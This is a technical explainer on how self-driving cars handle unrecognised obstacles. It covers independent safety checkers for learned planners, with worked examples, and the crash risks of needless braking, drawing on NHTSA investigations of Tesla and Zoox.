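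The researchers tested OccDriver in nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded traffic. Its collision score, where 1 is best, rose from 0.933 to 0.971 as they added these features. In a separate comparison, extending the predictions used in training from six seconds to eight lowered the collision score from 0.946 to 0.931, probably because the later predictions were too uncertain.

However, OccDriver draws its map from road users that other software has detected and tracked. If that software leaves out a mattress, the map will leave it out too. The results are good evidence that predicting filled space helps a planner deal with traffic, but they do not show whether it helps with unrecognised obstacles.

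### How an unlabelled object might move

The software can measure an object's velocity without a label. Jiménez-Bermejo and colleagues do this with thousands of imaginary particles that move across the grid. Particles that keep landing on filled cells gain weight, and their average motion gives each cell's velocity. The software then groups neighbouring cells that move in similar ways.

Designers can assume that the object will stay where it is, that it will continue at its tracked velocity, or that it could move anywhere in its reachable set. Suppose an unlabelled object is 3 m from the lane and moving towards it at 1.5 m/s, about walking pace. A car travelling at 20 m/s is 60 m from the point where the object would cross, so it will reach that point in three seconds.

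If the planner assumes the object is static, as Uber's software did for "other" objects, the car will not brake until the object reaches the lane two seconds later. The car is then only 20 m away. With a delay of 0.5 s and braking at 7 m/s², it reaches the crossing point at 16 m/s.

If the planner assumes the object keeps its velocity, it predicts that the object will be 1.5 m inside the lane when the car arrives. The car can start to respond at once and, after the same delay, brake at 4 m/s² to stop short of the object.

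To compute the reachable set, suppose the object can accelerate at 2 m/s² in any direction. It can move up to 1.5*t* + *t*² metres towards the lane in *t* seconds, so it could enter the lane after 1.1 s. After two seconds it could be anywhere from 4 m inside the edge of the lane to 4 m outside it.

| Assumption | Earliest entry into the lane | If the object keeps coming | If the object stops 1 m from the lane |
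|---|---|---|---|
| Static | never | the car brakes too late and arrives at 16 m/s | the car drives on |
| Tracked velocity | 2.0 s | the car stops in time | the car brakes briefly, then drives on |
| Reachable set | 1.1 s | the car stops in time | the car must slow to 7 m/s to pass |

The last two assumptions work equally well if the object keeps coming, but the reachable set costs much more if it stops. An object standing 1 m from the lane could enter it within one second. The car must therefore always be able to stop before reaching the object or get there within that second. This is possible only if the stopping distance is no longer than the distance the car covers in one second:

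0.5v + v²/14 ≤ v

The highest speed that meets this condition is 7 m/s, or 25 km/h. For an object standing 3 m from the lane, the limit rises to about 17 m/s.

Tracked velocity is probably the best default, but it depends on accurate measurement. If the speed in the example is wrong by 0.5 m/s in either direction, the object could enter the lane after 1.5 s or after 3 s. Velocity estimates are especially poor for new tracks. In one of the tests by Jiménez-Bermejo and colleagues, the grid showed an approaching vehicle as static because it had only just come into range. The software also marked the estimate as unreliable, and a planner could use that warning to allow for more movement until the estimate stabilises.

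Open-source systems leave some of this choice to developers. In Autoware, they can set the stopping module to stop for unknown objects or to ignore them. Apollo, a driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, has separate labels for unknown objects that can move and unknown objects that cannot. A planner can use different defaults for each, but the software still has to judge whether an object can move. If it mistakes a crouching person for a fixed object, the planner may assume that the person will not move.

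### Why meaning still matters

An occupancy map does not show whether the car can drive over an object, whether a stationary object is likely to move, or whether it is a person. Height helps determine the first, since a car can drive over flat cardboard but not a concrete block 30 cm high. But a person lying in the road may be about as high as a mattress or a heap of leaves. A planner that stops for all three will often stop unnecessarily, and one that ignores everything of that height may kill someone. If the car can avoid only one of the mattress and the person, the planner must be able to distinguish them.

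One possible remedy is to detect that an object is unfamiliar and trust its label less. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) show why in *Out-of-Distribution Semantic Occupancy Prediction*. In a real street scene, their occupancy network labelled a box on the road as a motorcycle. Another network often labelled animals and rubbish bags as bicycles or motorcycles, with high confidence. These errors matter little to a planner that only avoids filled space, but one that predicts motion from labels might predict that the box will move like a motorcycle.

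The detector looks for unusual patterns in the label scores. For compact objects such as cars, it measures how far a cell's scores differ from the average for that label. For large areas such as road, it measures how evenly the probability is spread across the labels. The detector correctly flagged the box.

The detector's overall results were weak. The researchers measured how often an unfamiliar cell received a higher anomaly score than an ordinary one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The detector scored 65.5 per cent on one set of images with artificial objects added, 65.4 per cent on real scenes and 47.9 per cent on another artificial set. It also gives the lowest possible anomaly score to any cell that the occupancy network predicts is empty, so it cannot flag an object the network has missed.

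### Assigning risk by reasoning

A car can also use written rules to infer risk from the situation. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (Janssen, Braat and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines a learned planner with a slower, rule-based planner. Every object starts at medium risk. An object behind the car drops to low risk, one that the car could reach in under two seconds generally rises to high, and an emergency vehicle is always high. The software turns these levels into a map of risk around each object and adds the risk of crossing lane markings, entering a junction or leaving the road. If the learned planner's path crosses an area where the total exceeds 0.7, the rule-based planner takes over.

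The medium-risk default is useful for an object without a label, but the size of the risky area still depends on whether the object is labelled a car, a pedestrian or an emergency vehicle, and there is no entry for anything else. For a medium-risk object half a metre wide, ignoring other risks, the system's formula triggers the second planner when a path beside the object comes within 4.2 m of its centre if the label is "pedestrian", but only within 1.1 m if it is "car". A wrong label could remove most of the clearance.

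Janssen and colleagues simulated a car or ambulance running a red light in 160 variations. The learned planner alone hit the other vehicle in 48 runs, and the combined system did so in five. The combined system also hit trees or fences in seven runs, all at the same junction, while trying to steer away. A newer learned planner had eight vehicle collisions and hit no trees or fences, so better training prevented almost as many vehicle collisions in this test. The combined system also ran slower than real time and took some information straight from the simulator, including which vehicles were ambulances. None of the runs involved an unfamiliar object.

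Other drivers' behaviour is another source of evidence. If several cars ahead change lanes at the same place, a human driver will suspect an obstacle there before seeing it. *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning* (Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a rule. The software infers an obstacle if at least two vehicles change lanes close together within 20 seconds and no junction explains it.

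In simulations with a stopped vehicle blocking the road, the rule identified the obstruction in every frame, while the perception software alone identified it in 23 to 93 per cent. This is weak evidence for the rule, because every frame contained both an obstruction and a group of cars changing lanes. A harder test used animals absent from the perception software's training data, and applied the rule only when the software was very uncertain. The software alone found none of the animals, but adding the rule raised detection to 29 per cent in one simulated town and 33 per cent in another, with no false alarms.

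The method's great strength is that the car doesn't need to see the obstacle, let alone identify it. But it can't help the first car to arrive or a car on an empty road. It also wouldn't help if only one car ahead swerved round a mattress, because the rule needs at least two.

### Chains, low debris and smoke

Some thin objects barely show up as filled space in lidar data. The four-layer lidar that Jiménez-Bermejo and colleagues used has layers 0.8 degrees apart, which leaves a 28 cm gap at 20 m, so a chain 2 cm thick can hang between two layers. More layers narrow the gap, but a thin object may still return a signal in only some scans.

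The chain can then disappear from the map. In the log-odds example, one return adds 0.85 and three beams passing above or below together subtract 1.22, so the probability that the cell is filled falls to 0.41. Some of Waymo's collisions with chains may have happened this way. Capping L would not prevent this. Designers could give returns more weight than passing beams, but false returns from rain and dust would also stay on the map longer.

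Software has difficulty separating low debris from the ground. The categorised grid marks an obstacle as unreliable if it is below a minimum height, and a mattress could be that low. In the tests, the grid marked some roadside vegetation as unreliable too. A planner that ignored unreliable cells might drive into the mattress, while one that braked for all of them would often brake for plants.

Smoke causes the opposite error, a false alarm, because it can reflect lidar pulses as a wall does. Filtering out the smoke does not reveal what is behind it, and unless the software identifies the smoke as coming from a fire, the planner has no basis for predicting people and hoses in the road. Flood water and closed lanes are harder still, because the danger may be in space that looks free.

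Learned occupancy estimates can also be wrong about rare shapes. A camera-based network infers depth, and the hidden sides of objects, from patterns in its training data. When Huang, He and colleagues replaced CGOcc's initial depth estimates with a uniform depth, the overlap between predicted and actual filled space fell from 56.3 to 51.4 per cent, even though the rest of the network could adjust. An oddly shaped object can mislead such a network about whether space is filled, as well as what fills it. The argument that occupancy is measured directly therefore applies to lidar maps, but much less to cars that rely on cameras alone.

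## The case for an independent check on a learned planner

A planner trained on human driving can merge, pass double-parked vans and give way to hesitant pedestrians better than most rules an engineer could write, but nobody can prove that it will never drive into a pole. Some designers therefore let the learned planner propose paths and add a much simpler checker to reject unsafe ones.

This division of work makes sense because it is easier to check a path than to find a good one. *SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021), a paper from Toyota's self-driving division, argues that human-like driving is very hard to write down as a formula, and Tesla's Elluswamy argues much the same. But rules against hitting obstacles or exceeding the car's physical limits are far easier to write. For example, the checker has to test whether a proposed merge would cause a collision, but it doesn't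 have to work out when to merge.

A small checker can also stay the same while the planner changes. If the car's safety depends mainly on the checker, developers can retrain the planner every week and keep much of the evidence they have gathered. This partly answers the objection by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues that every change would mean starting the test driving again.

Separate components also need less test data. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025), a paper on BMW's approach, gives the example of a car that brakes when at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, one sensor misses the pedestrian twice, another misses once and the third never misses. If the sensors fail independently, the car's estimated chance of a miss is about 1 in 90,000. To support that estimate by testing the car as a single unit,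 BMW would need about 100,000 successful stops, or 100 times as much data.

A checker can reject a path only for a danger that appears in its own input. The main designs differ most in where that input comes from.

### One cycle of proposal, check and fallback

SafetyNet is a good example of the basic cycle because its checks are few and simple:

1. The planner proposes a path and a speed for the next few seconds.
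2. The checker tests whether the car can physically drive the path, using limits on acceleration, jerk and steering that engineers measured on a real car.
3. It tests whether the path breaks a traffic rule, such as by running a red light, ignoring right of way or leaving the drivable surface.
4. It compares each planned position with the predicted positions of other road users and with known static obstacles. It also requires a minimum distance and time gap.
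5. If the path passes every test, the car follows it. If not, the software generates simple alternatives along the lane, which hold a speed, keep a distance from the vehicle ahead or stop.
6. The software applies the same tests to the alternatives and picks the one that passes and is closest to the planner's proposal.
7. The cycle starts again with new sensor data.

Suppose the planner's path would keep the car at 10 m/s with a mattress 25 m ahead, and the checker's input includes the mattress. The path fails the collision test because the car would reach the mattress in 2.5 seconds. The software then tests a gentle stop at 2.5 m/s², which takes 20 m, and an emergency stop at 7 m/s², which takes about 7 m. Both pass. After two seconds, the car would have travelled 20 m on the original plan, 15 m in the gentle stop and 7 m in the emergency stop. The software chooses the gentle stop because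 it is the safe option closest to the original plan. This rule tends to give the mildest correction that works.

*Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) describes a series of fallbacks for when no alternative passes the check. The car first continues along the last path it planned, if that is still safe. If not, it follows a fail-safe path, and if the assumptions behind that path no longer hold, it makes an emergency stop. The software doesn't check the emergency stop, because there is nothing left to replace it with. This is a weakness on some roads. Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Safety Shell* that a car that stops in a motorway lane or on a railway crossing is not safe.

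### Checking against the planner's own object list

Vitelli and colleagues trained their planner on 300 hours of human driving and tested it in simulations based on another 80 hours, with and without the check and fallback.

| Events per 1,000 simulated miles | Planner alone | With check and fallback | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 | −95% |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 | −40% |
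| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 | −92% |
| Passive behaviour | 213.9 | 277.0 | +29.5% |

A car counted as passive if it drove more than 5 m/s slower than the recorded car and had fallen behind it. Any approach to within 5 cm counted as a collision. Even with the fallback, the simulated car had about one collision every 217 miles. These results don't measure the safety of current cars, but they do show how much a simple check could improve a weak planner in 2021.

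The fallback kept collisions close to zero even when the planner had trained on less than 50 hours of driving. It also made braking smoother, which is surprising for a component that vetoes plans. In a road test in San Francisco with safety drivers on board, the fallback controlled the car for about 7.9 per cent of the driving time. The test covered just over 150 miles, far too few to estimate a crash rate.

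Many of the rejected plans contained errors that a person would find obvious. The planner took corners too tightly and sometimes treated a bus as if it were the size of a car. The checker caught these errors because its input included the correct size of the bus.

SafetyNet's checker could not have caught a bus that the car's ordinary perception software had missed, because the planner and checker both relied on that software. The simulation was also built from recorded perception output, so no missed object could appear in it, and the 95 per cent reduction applies only to bad plans around known objects. In their survey of checker designs, Hanselaar and colleagues likewise conclude that a checker cannot detect errors in the planner's description of the road if it uses the same description.

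### A second way to detect obstacles

*Synergistic Redundancy* (Bansal, Yu and colleagues, 2022) gives the checker its own obstacle detector. The main system, Baidu's Apollo, uses neural networks to find and label objects. A lidar clustering method runs beside it and, like Autoware's, does not need labels. If the clustering finds an obstacle that Apollo missed, and the car might not stop in time to avoid it, the safety software applies the emergency brake.

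The clustering is simple enough for its developers to calculate when it must succeed. For the simulated lidar in their tests, it always detects an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x*, both in metres, if

y ≥ 0.037x − 0.034

The obstacle must also be wider than the gap between neighbouring beams, and the beams must return normally. The back of a car 0.75 m high is certain to be detected within 21 m. Braking at 7.5 m/s² with almost no delay, the self-driving car can stop in that distance from 17.7 m/s (about 64 km/h), so this is its speed limit.

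The guarantee is much weaker for lower objects. Detection of a mattress 20 cm thick is guaranteed only within 6.3 m, which would limit the car to about 9.6 m/s, or 35 km/h. The clustering may well detect the mattress earlier, but nobody can rely on that. A guarantee that covers a stopped car may therefore not cover much of the debris that falls off trucks.

Bansal and colleagues tested the system in a simulator with a vehicle parked in the car's path. They ran each combination of eight starting speeds and ten distances ten times. When they made Apollo fail to detect the parked vehicle and the car started below its calculated speed limit, the results matched those of a car that braked fully from the start. The clustering took 7 milliseconds on average, compared with 69 for Apollo's lidar-based object detection.

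The safety software helps with objects the main system has missed, but not with those it has detected and whose risk it has underestimated. Bansal and colleagues illustrate this important gap with a deer that jumps in front of the car. If Apollo fails to detect the deer, the safety software brakes. Once Apollo detects it, the safety software stops intervening, even if the car then hits the deer. This is deliberate, since hitting a deer may be better than swerving into another vehicle, and the safety software cannot compare the two.

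*Certified Control*, from researchers at MIT, avoids this restriction by testing the proposed action itself against sensor data. According to Bansal and colleagues, it overrides the main system only when a perception error affects what the car is about to do. Its developers tested it in simulation and on a physical model racecar, for lidar obstacle detection and camera-based lane following. More recently, *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a perception system that backs up its neural networks with simpler, non-AI algorithms.

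### Several complete driving systems

In all these designs, the fallback can do little except slow down or stop. The Safety Shell instead uses two or more channels, each a complete driving system with its own perception and planner. An arbiter tests every channel's path against every channel's description of the road, so one channel can detect a danger in another's plan and also take over the driving.

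For each path, the arbiter calculates how long the car can follow it before emergency braking becomes necessary. In the tests, a path with at least 1.9 seconds left counted as safe, and the car braked at 0.4 seconds if no channel offered a safe alternative. Between those limits, the arbiter gave the preferred channel some time to correct itself before switching to another.

In one test, the preferred channel placed a pedestrian well away from the road. The second channel correctly placed the pedestrian near the road and predicted a crossing. Based on the second channel's description, the preferred path had 1.6 seconds left. The second channel could take over only when 1.5 seconds remained, so the arbiter waited a tenth of a second, then switched. The car continued safely without an emergency stop. If the second channel had been wrong about the pedestrian and corrected itself in that tenth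 of a second, the car would not have changed its plan.

Hanselaar and colleagues compared the Safety Shell with an RSS-based design that has three perception systems but only one planner. When the planner's output breaks the RSS limits, the RSS-based design restricts the car's movements, usually by braking. Both designs avoided every collision when the main channel had a fault, but they differed in how often the car reached its destination in a reasonable time.

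| Fault in one channel | RSS-based design | Safety Shell |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong prediction about a merging vehicle | 100% | 100% |
| Missed pedestrian or vehicle | 50% | 100% |
| Pedestrian in the wrong place | 100% | 100% |
| Dangerous path around a known object | 50% | 100% |
| False detection of a pedestrian in the lane | 0% | 100% |
| False detection of a pedestrian during a left turn | 89% | 100% |

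The RSS-based design did badly when something stayed in front of the car. If the main planner did not account for a pedestrian walking along the lane, the design could brake but not plan a way round the pedestrian. The Safety Shell switched to a channel that could. For the false detection in the lane, the RSS-based design braked at 8 m/s², while the Safety Shell's strongest braking averaged 0.2 m/s².

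These results make a good case for a fallback system that can drive the car. They are weaker evidence about how often such a system would prevent crashes, because each perception system was accurate except for the fault the researchers introduced. The researchers call it a fallacy to generalise from these tests to all traffic. A car with several complete driving systems would also cost more, and each extra system would have to be good enough to drive.

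### Why a majority vote cannot steer

Three independent systems can decide by majority vote whether to brake in an emergency. In BMW's simplified example, camera, radar and lidar channels each track objects and check the distance ahead, and the car brakes hard if at least two of them request it. If one channel detects an object that isn't there or misses one that is, the other two can outvote it.

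A majority vote among three systems can fail for steering because there are more than two options. One system might propose turning left, another turning right and the third going straight on, or each might place the lane in a slightly different position. Averaging the proposals can be worse than choosing any one of them. If one system would pass a pole on the left and another would pass it on the right, the average path runs into the pole.

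*Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, a 2024 presentation by Mobileye's two leaders, Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, proposes a way round this problem called Primary-Guardian-Fallback. The primary system proposes a path or a lane position. The guardian only judges whether that proposal is valid, which is a yes-or-no question rather than a choice among countless paths. The car uses the primary's proposal if the guardian accepts it and the fallback's answer otherwise.

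For a strictly yes-or-no decision, a system with a primary, a guardian and a fallback gives the same result as a majority vote. Mobileye gives the example of a camera as primary, radar as guardian and lidar as fallback, each used to decide whether to brake. If the camera and radar outputs agree, the car follows them. If they disagree, the lidar output must match one of them, so following the lidar means following the majority.

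In Mobileye's version the fallback is another complete driving system, so if the guardian raises a false alarm, the car can follow a different path instead of stopping. The design fails if the guardian approves a bad path, or if it rejects the primary's path and the fallback's path is bad. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz proved that errors become much rarer if the three systems fail independently, but their theorem describes an idealised system and is not based on measurements from cars.

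### The neuro-symbolic guard of August 2026

Most of these designs check a path. Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, check the final command to the steering, throttle and brakes. "Neuro-symbolic" means that the system combines a neural network with explicit rules. The network stays exactly as it was, and five rules limit what the car may do with its output:

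- **Planned path:** the car may not drive into a solid obstacle on its intended path.
- **Speed:** the car must stay within the urban speed limit.
- **Red lights:** the car must stop if it can no longer continue safely through the junction.
- **Pedestrians:** the car must give way early to anyone in the crossing area ahead or about to enter it.
- **Steering:** the faster the car is going, the less sharply it may steer.

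The guard represents throttle and braking as one number, from 1 for full throttle to −1 for full braking. For a red light, it calculates the highest speed from which the car could still stop in time, √(2*ad*), where *a* is the braking rate and *d* is the distance to the stop line. It subtracts this from the current speed and brakes in proportion to the excess. Suppose the stop line is 10 m away and the car can reliably brake at 5 m/s². The highest safe speed is then 10 m/s, so a car travelling at 12 m/s is 2 m/s too fast. If the guard is set to brake fully for an excess of 4 m/s, it requires half braking, or −0.5.

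If the network requests a throttle of 0.6, the guard changes it to −0.5 and leaves the steering unchanged. If the network already requests −0.7, the guard changes nothing. When several rules apply, the guard applies the strictest limit. Every correction can be traced to a specific rule, which would help investigators after a crash.

#### Two channels and a planned path

The obstacle rule uses two perception channels. One starts from labelled objects in the camera images and adds their speed from radar. The other uses radar alone and treats any solid object as an obstacle. The guard calculates a limit from each channel, using a stopping distance much like the one in RSS, and applies the stricter limit. The car can therefore still stop for a mattress that the camera software cannot identify, if the radar detects it.

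Braking for every radar return would make the car almost unusable, since streets are full of parked cars, signs and railings. The guard therefore considers only objects within a corridor around the planned path. If the road curves left and a car is parked at the kerb straight ahead, a checker that monitors a fixed box in front of the self-driving car would brake for the parked car. The guard measures the parked car's distance from the curved path. If the nearest distance is 2.5 m and the corridor extends 1.5 m to each side, the guard does not brake for it. For the same reason, the guard does not brake needlessly for oncoming cars on a bend.

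The corridor narrows when the planned path makes a sustained move to one side, because the network may be steering round the obstacle. Otherwise the guard could block the manoeuvre that would avoid a collision. The guard also keeps allowing for a confirmed obstacle that briefly disappears from its input, which would help with the kind of lost track seen in several recalls.

#### What the guard changed

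Patiño Idarraga and colleagues ran one of the more relevant tests for unrecognised obstacles. They tested the guard on TransFuser v6, an end-to-end planner, in a driving simulator, using 100 pairs of short routes with rare hazards. Both routes in a pair had the same road and hazard, but one used objects like those in training and the other used unfamiliar objects or arrangements.

| Result | Planner alone | With the guard |
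|---|---|---|
| Routes completed cleanly, familiar objects | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| Routes completed cleanly, unfamiliar objects | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Routes with a pedestrian collision | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Routes with a collision with a fixed object | 15.0% | 7.7% |
| Routes with a vehicle collision | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Routes on which the car was penalised for driving too slowly | 72.3% | 92.0% |

The guard helped with unfamiliar objects but did slightly more harm than good with familiar ones. On another set of familiar scenarios, it reduced the share of successful routes from 99.0 to 94.8 per cent. This is to be expected, because the guard can only restrict the planner, and when the planner already drives well, any intervention is likely to delay the car without preventing a crash.

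The improvement on unfamiliar routes is probably too large to be chance, but the comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the unguarded scores came from a public leaderboard while the researchers ran the guarded planner themselves. The collision counts are also small. Across three runs of each of 100 routes, the number of runs with a pedestrian collision fell from about 19 to 9.

The simulator's radar may also be more reliable than a real one, which can get weak reflections from foam and dry wood and strong ones from a metal drain cover. The guard is only partly independent, because its inputs other than radar, including the camera detections and the planned path, come from the network it is checking.

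One of the remaining failures shows the limit of any checker that can only restrict commands. The planner chose a route into the oncoming lane, and the guard stopped the car. That prevented a collision, but the guard could not provide a safe path, so the car stayed there until time ran out.

### What companies have put on the road

Waymo calls its separate check on the planner's paths a "rigorous onboard validation layer". The large model behind Waymo's software also supplies some of the information the check uses, including objects, their attributes and the road layout. The layer may therefore make its decisions separately without having an entirely separate source of information.

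Waymo's crash record does not show how much the layer contributes. Measuring this would require figures such as how many paths the layer rejects, how many of those would have caused a crash, and how often it rejects a safe one. Waymo's description includes none of these, so it is useful evidence of how Waymo has arranged its software but not of how well the check works. Jones (2025), in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, treats the description as an attempt to build trust after several deadly incidents involving pets.

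BMW has published more about the design of its Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h and lets the driver look away from the road. The main planner uses all the sensors together. Separate calculations based on individual sensors set safety limits, and if the car breaks at least two of these, the software switches to a fallback path. Werling and colleagues compare this with Primary-Guardian-Fallback. They chose the numbers in their paper to explain the method, so the 1 in 90,000 chance of a miss is not the BMW's actual performance.

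Mobileye describes two separate perception subsystems, one using only cameras and the other using lidar and radar, so that one may detect an object the other misses. NVIDIA runs a conventional safety stack in parallel with an end-to-end planner. An earlier NVIDIA design, Safety Force Field, set safe distances by rule, and Hanselaar and colleagues classify it among the designs that rely on the planner's own description of the road. A parallel stack would help with unrecognised obstacles only if it could detect them independently of the planner.

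### A pole rated harmless

Suppose a robotaxi is pulling over at 3 m/s, as in Waymo's utility-pole crash, and the planner's path runs through a pole 6 m ahead. The perception software has located the pole correctly but rated it harmless. With a delay of 0.5 s and braking at 4 m/s², the car needs 2.6 m to stop, so it could stop well before the pole.

If the checker uses the same score as the planner, it discards the pole as harmless, finds nothing else in the path and approves the plan. Every later check starts from the same wrong score and gives the same result, so the car hits the pole two seconds later.

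A checker can avoid this mistake without new sensor data by using the pole's position and ignoring its score. The path and the pole overlap, so the checker rejects the path. This works only if the pole is still on the object list when the checker receives it, so it fails if the perception software first removes objects rated harmless.

A checker that reads raw lidar returns doesn't depend on the list. It removes the ground points, marks out the strip of road the car would cover and looks for remaining points inside it. If the lidar's beams are 0.2 degrees apart, they are about 2 cm apart at 6 m, so a pole 30 cm wide returns about 14 points in each layer of the scan. The checker rejects the path regardless of the damage score, and the car stops more than 3 m short of the pole.

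The named designs would probably respond to the pole as follows.

| Design | Information about the pole | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyNet | its position on the shared object list | rejects the path if the pole is on the list |
| Synergistic Redundancy | a lidar cluster, compared with the object list | does not intervene, because the main system has already detected the pole |
| Safety Shell | the other channels' descriptions and estimates of severity | changes channel or brakes if another channel rates the pole dangerous |
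| Primary-Guardian-Fallback | whatever input its designers give the guardian | uses the fallback's path if the guardian treats the pole as an obstacle |
| The 2026 guard | camera detections and radar returns near the path | brakes if either channel detects the pole |

Synergistic Redundancy has the most carefully analysed detector of the five, but it would let the car hit the pole. The checker therefore needs separate sensor data and also has to test the proposed path against that data, even when the main system has detected the object and ignored it.

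The 2026 guard does this, but it could work less well when the car pulls over. A pull-over is a sustained move to one side, so the guard might misclassify it as an evasive manoeuvre and narrow its corridor. The narrower corridor would still include a pole in the middle of the path, but might exclude one that would only hit the car's front corner.

The raw-lidar checker has the opposite weakness, because it would also stop the car in the alley for tall weeds that the planner had correctly rated harmless.

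## What unnecessary braking costs

The harm a car does by stopping for tall weeds depends on how hard it brakes and who is behind it. At walking pace in an empty alley, the passengers lose a few seconds, but on a fast road with a motorcycle close behind, someone may be hurt. Wide margins produce many false alarms, so the case for them depends on false alarms doing little harm. Under the expected-cost rule, if a needless stop does ten times as much harm, the risk at which a car should brake rises from 0.001 to about 0.01.

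### Tesla: thousands of reports and no known crash

In February 2022 NHTSA began investigating reports that Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y slowed suddenly for no visible reason while cruise control or Tesla's driver-assistance software was on. Owners call this phantom braking. NHTSA's opening report, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), lists 354 complaints and covers an estimated 416,000 cars. Its June 2026 closing report, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), covers 695,000 cars and 1,182 complaints to the agency. Adding Tesla's own records and removing duplicates gives a total of about 25,900 incidents.

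NHTSA identified no collisions among them. Typically, a car at highway speed lost 10 to 20 mph in one to three seconds. Losing 15 mph in two seconds means braking at about 3.4 m/s² on average, half the limit Uber had set for its test cars. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars did not stop or leave their lanes. Many incidents happened in sunshine with shadows on the road. Tesla updated the software in February and March 2022, and reports later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026.

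If one in 8,600 such incidents caused a crash, a run of 25,900 without any would happen only about one time in 20. The true rate is probably lower, because many drivers never report a brief slowdown, while a driver hit from behind would have good reason to complain. This is fairly strong evidence that brief, moderate braking rarely causes a crash when a driver can override it, but much weaker evidence about a robotaxi that brakes to a standstill with nobody to press the accelerator. NHTSA also stated that closing the case did not mean it had found the cars free of safety defects.

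### Zoox: three injuries from a fleet of 258

NHTSA began investigating sudden braking by Zoox vehicles in May 2024 and concluded that hard braking in the company's fleet of 258 had contributed to four collisions (*Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles*, 2025). All four involved vulnerable road users, a group that includes cyclists and motorcyclists, and three caused injuries. Two of the crashes were rear-end collisions that injured motorcyclists, according to Claims Journal (2025).

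Zoox filed a recall in March 2025 because its cars could brake hard when a cyclist entered a nearby crosswalk or when a motorcyclist approached quickly from behind (NHTSA, 2025). Braking in the second situation makes a crash more likely because it takes away the room the motorcyclist needs. Motorcycles struck two of the cars, both retrofitted test vehicles, according to The Robot Report's *Zoox issues voluntary software recall for 258 vehicles* (2025). Zoox keeps a safety driver in those vehicles, so having a person at the wheel did not prevent the crashes.

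Zoox had updated every affected vehicle by 7 November 2024, and NHTSA concluded from the company's data that the update had worked. The agency did not publish how often the cars had braked hard without a crash, so outsiders cannot calculate the crash risk per false alarm.

Heavy trucks may be at more risk than cars. NHTSA has been investigating false automatic braking in some Freightliner trucks since May 2023. Land Line's *NHTSA*, a November 2026 article for truck drivers, reports 18 complaints, some about trucks that stopped completely in a travel lane. Land Line's opinion piece *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates* describes a false activation on a snowy Michigan highway that made a truck jackknife and nearly hit the median. We can't tell how common this is from one anecdote told by opponents of a braking mandate, but the account is plausible because a slippery road leaves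 little grip for a sudden stop.

A gentle stop can also be dangerous if the car stops in the wrong place. Zoox issued a recall in December 2025 because its vehicles had crossed lane lines near junctions and sometimes stopped in front of oncoming traffic. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) lists the software's mislabelling of double-parked vehicles as one of the causes. No collisions had resulted.

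### Why the hardness of the braking matters

Suppose a robotaxi is travelling at 20 m/s and another car is following 20 m, or one second, behind at the same speed. The robotaxi brakes for a plastic bag. The driver behind takes 1.5 s to react and then brakes at 7 m/s².

| Braking by the robotaxi | Speed difference when the driver behind starts to brake | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s² | 3.0 m/s | the gap never falls below 16.9 m |
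| 3.4 m/s² | 5.1 m/s | the gap never falls below 12.6 m |
| 5 m/s² | 7.5 m/s | both cars stop, 1.4 m apart |
| 7 m/s² | 10.5 m/s | the car behind hits the robotaxi at a closing speed of 10.5 m/s |

In the third row, the driver behind is at the limit of what they can cope with, and distraction or a wet road would cause a crash. *Impact of ADAS and V2X Penetration Rates on Cooperative Active Safety* (2026) describes how the first driver behind a braking car may avoid a collision while delays add up along the line of traffic and cause one further back.

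This calculation may explain much of the difference between the two investigations. Tesla's typical incident fell near the second row and ended within seconds, while Zoox's recall was for hard braking. But NHTSA did not publish the deceleration in the Zoox crashes, so this is a guess.

### How US rules test for false activation

The new US standard for automatic emergency braking limits needless braking. These systems apply the brakes when a crash is imminent and the driver has not braked enough. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* includes two tests in which the car approaches something harmless at 80 km/h. In one, a 25 mm thick steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks lies flat in the lane, where it can produce a strong radar reflection. In the other, the car drives between two stationary dummy vehicles 4.5 m apart.

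Testers run each test with and without pressing the brake pedal. The car fails if it adds 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) or more to the braking that the pedal alone would produce. Consumer Reports, a product-testing organisation, wanted the limit to be zero. NHTSA replied that very light braking is hard to distinguish from wind and tyre drag, and that braking below 0.25 g is unlikely to cause a crash. Tesla's typical incidents were probably above that level but led to no known collision, which suggests the limit is reasonably cautious.

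The tests cover very little of what makes a self-driving car brake needlessly. The standard requires a dry road without debris and rules out testing in fog or smoke, so a car could pass both tests and still brake for plastic bags. NHTSA calls the tests a baseline and "by no means comprehensive". Industry groups argued that two scenarios are a poor guide to false alarms in real driving. Their objection was reasonable, but so was the agency's reply that it should still test some situations even though it cannot test them all.

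The same standard requires cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead in tests at up to 100 km/h. Honda told NHTSA that to achieve this, current systems would have to brake when their recognition of obstacles is much less reliable. A carmaker could lower its detection threshold to pass the collision tests, still pass the two false-activation tests, and sell a car that brakes without need more often than before.

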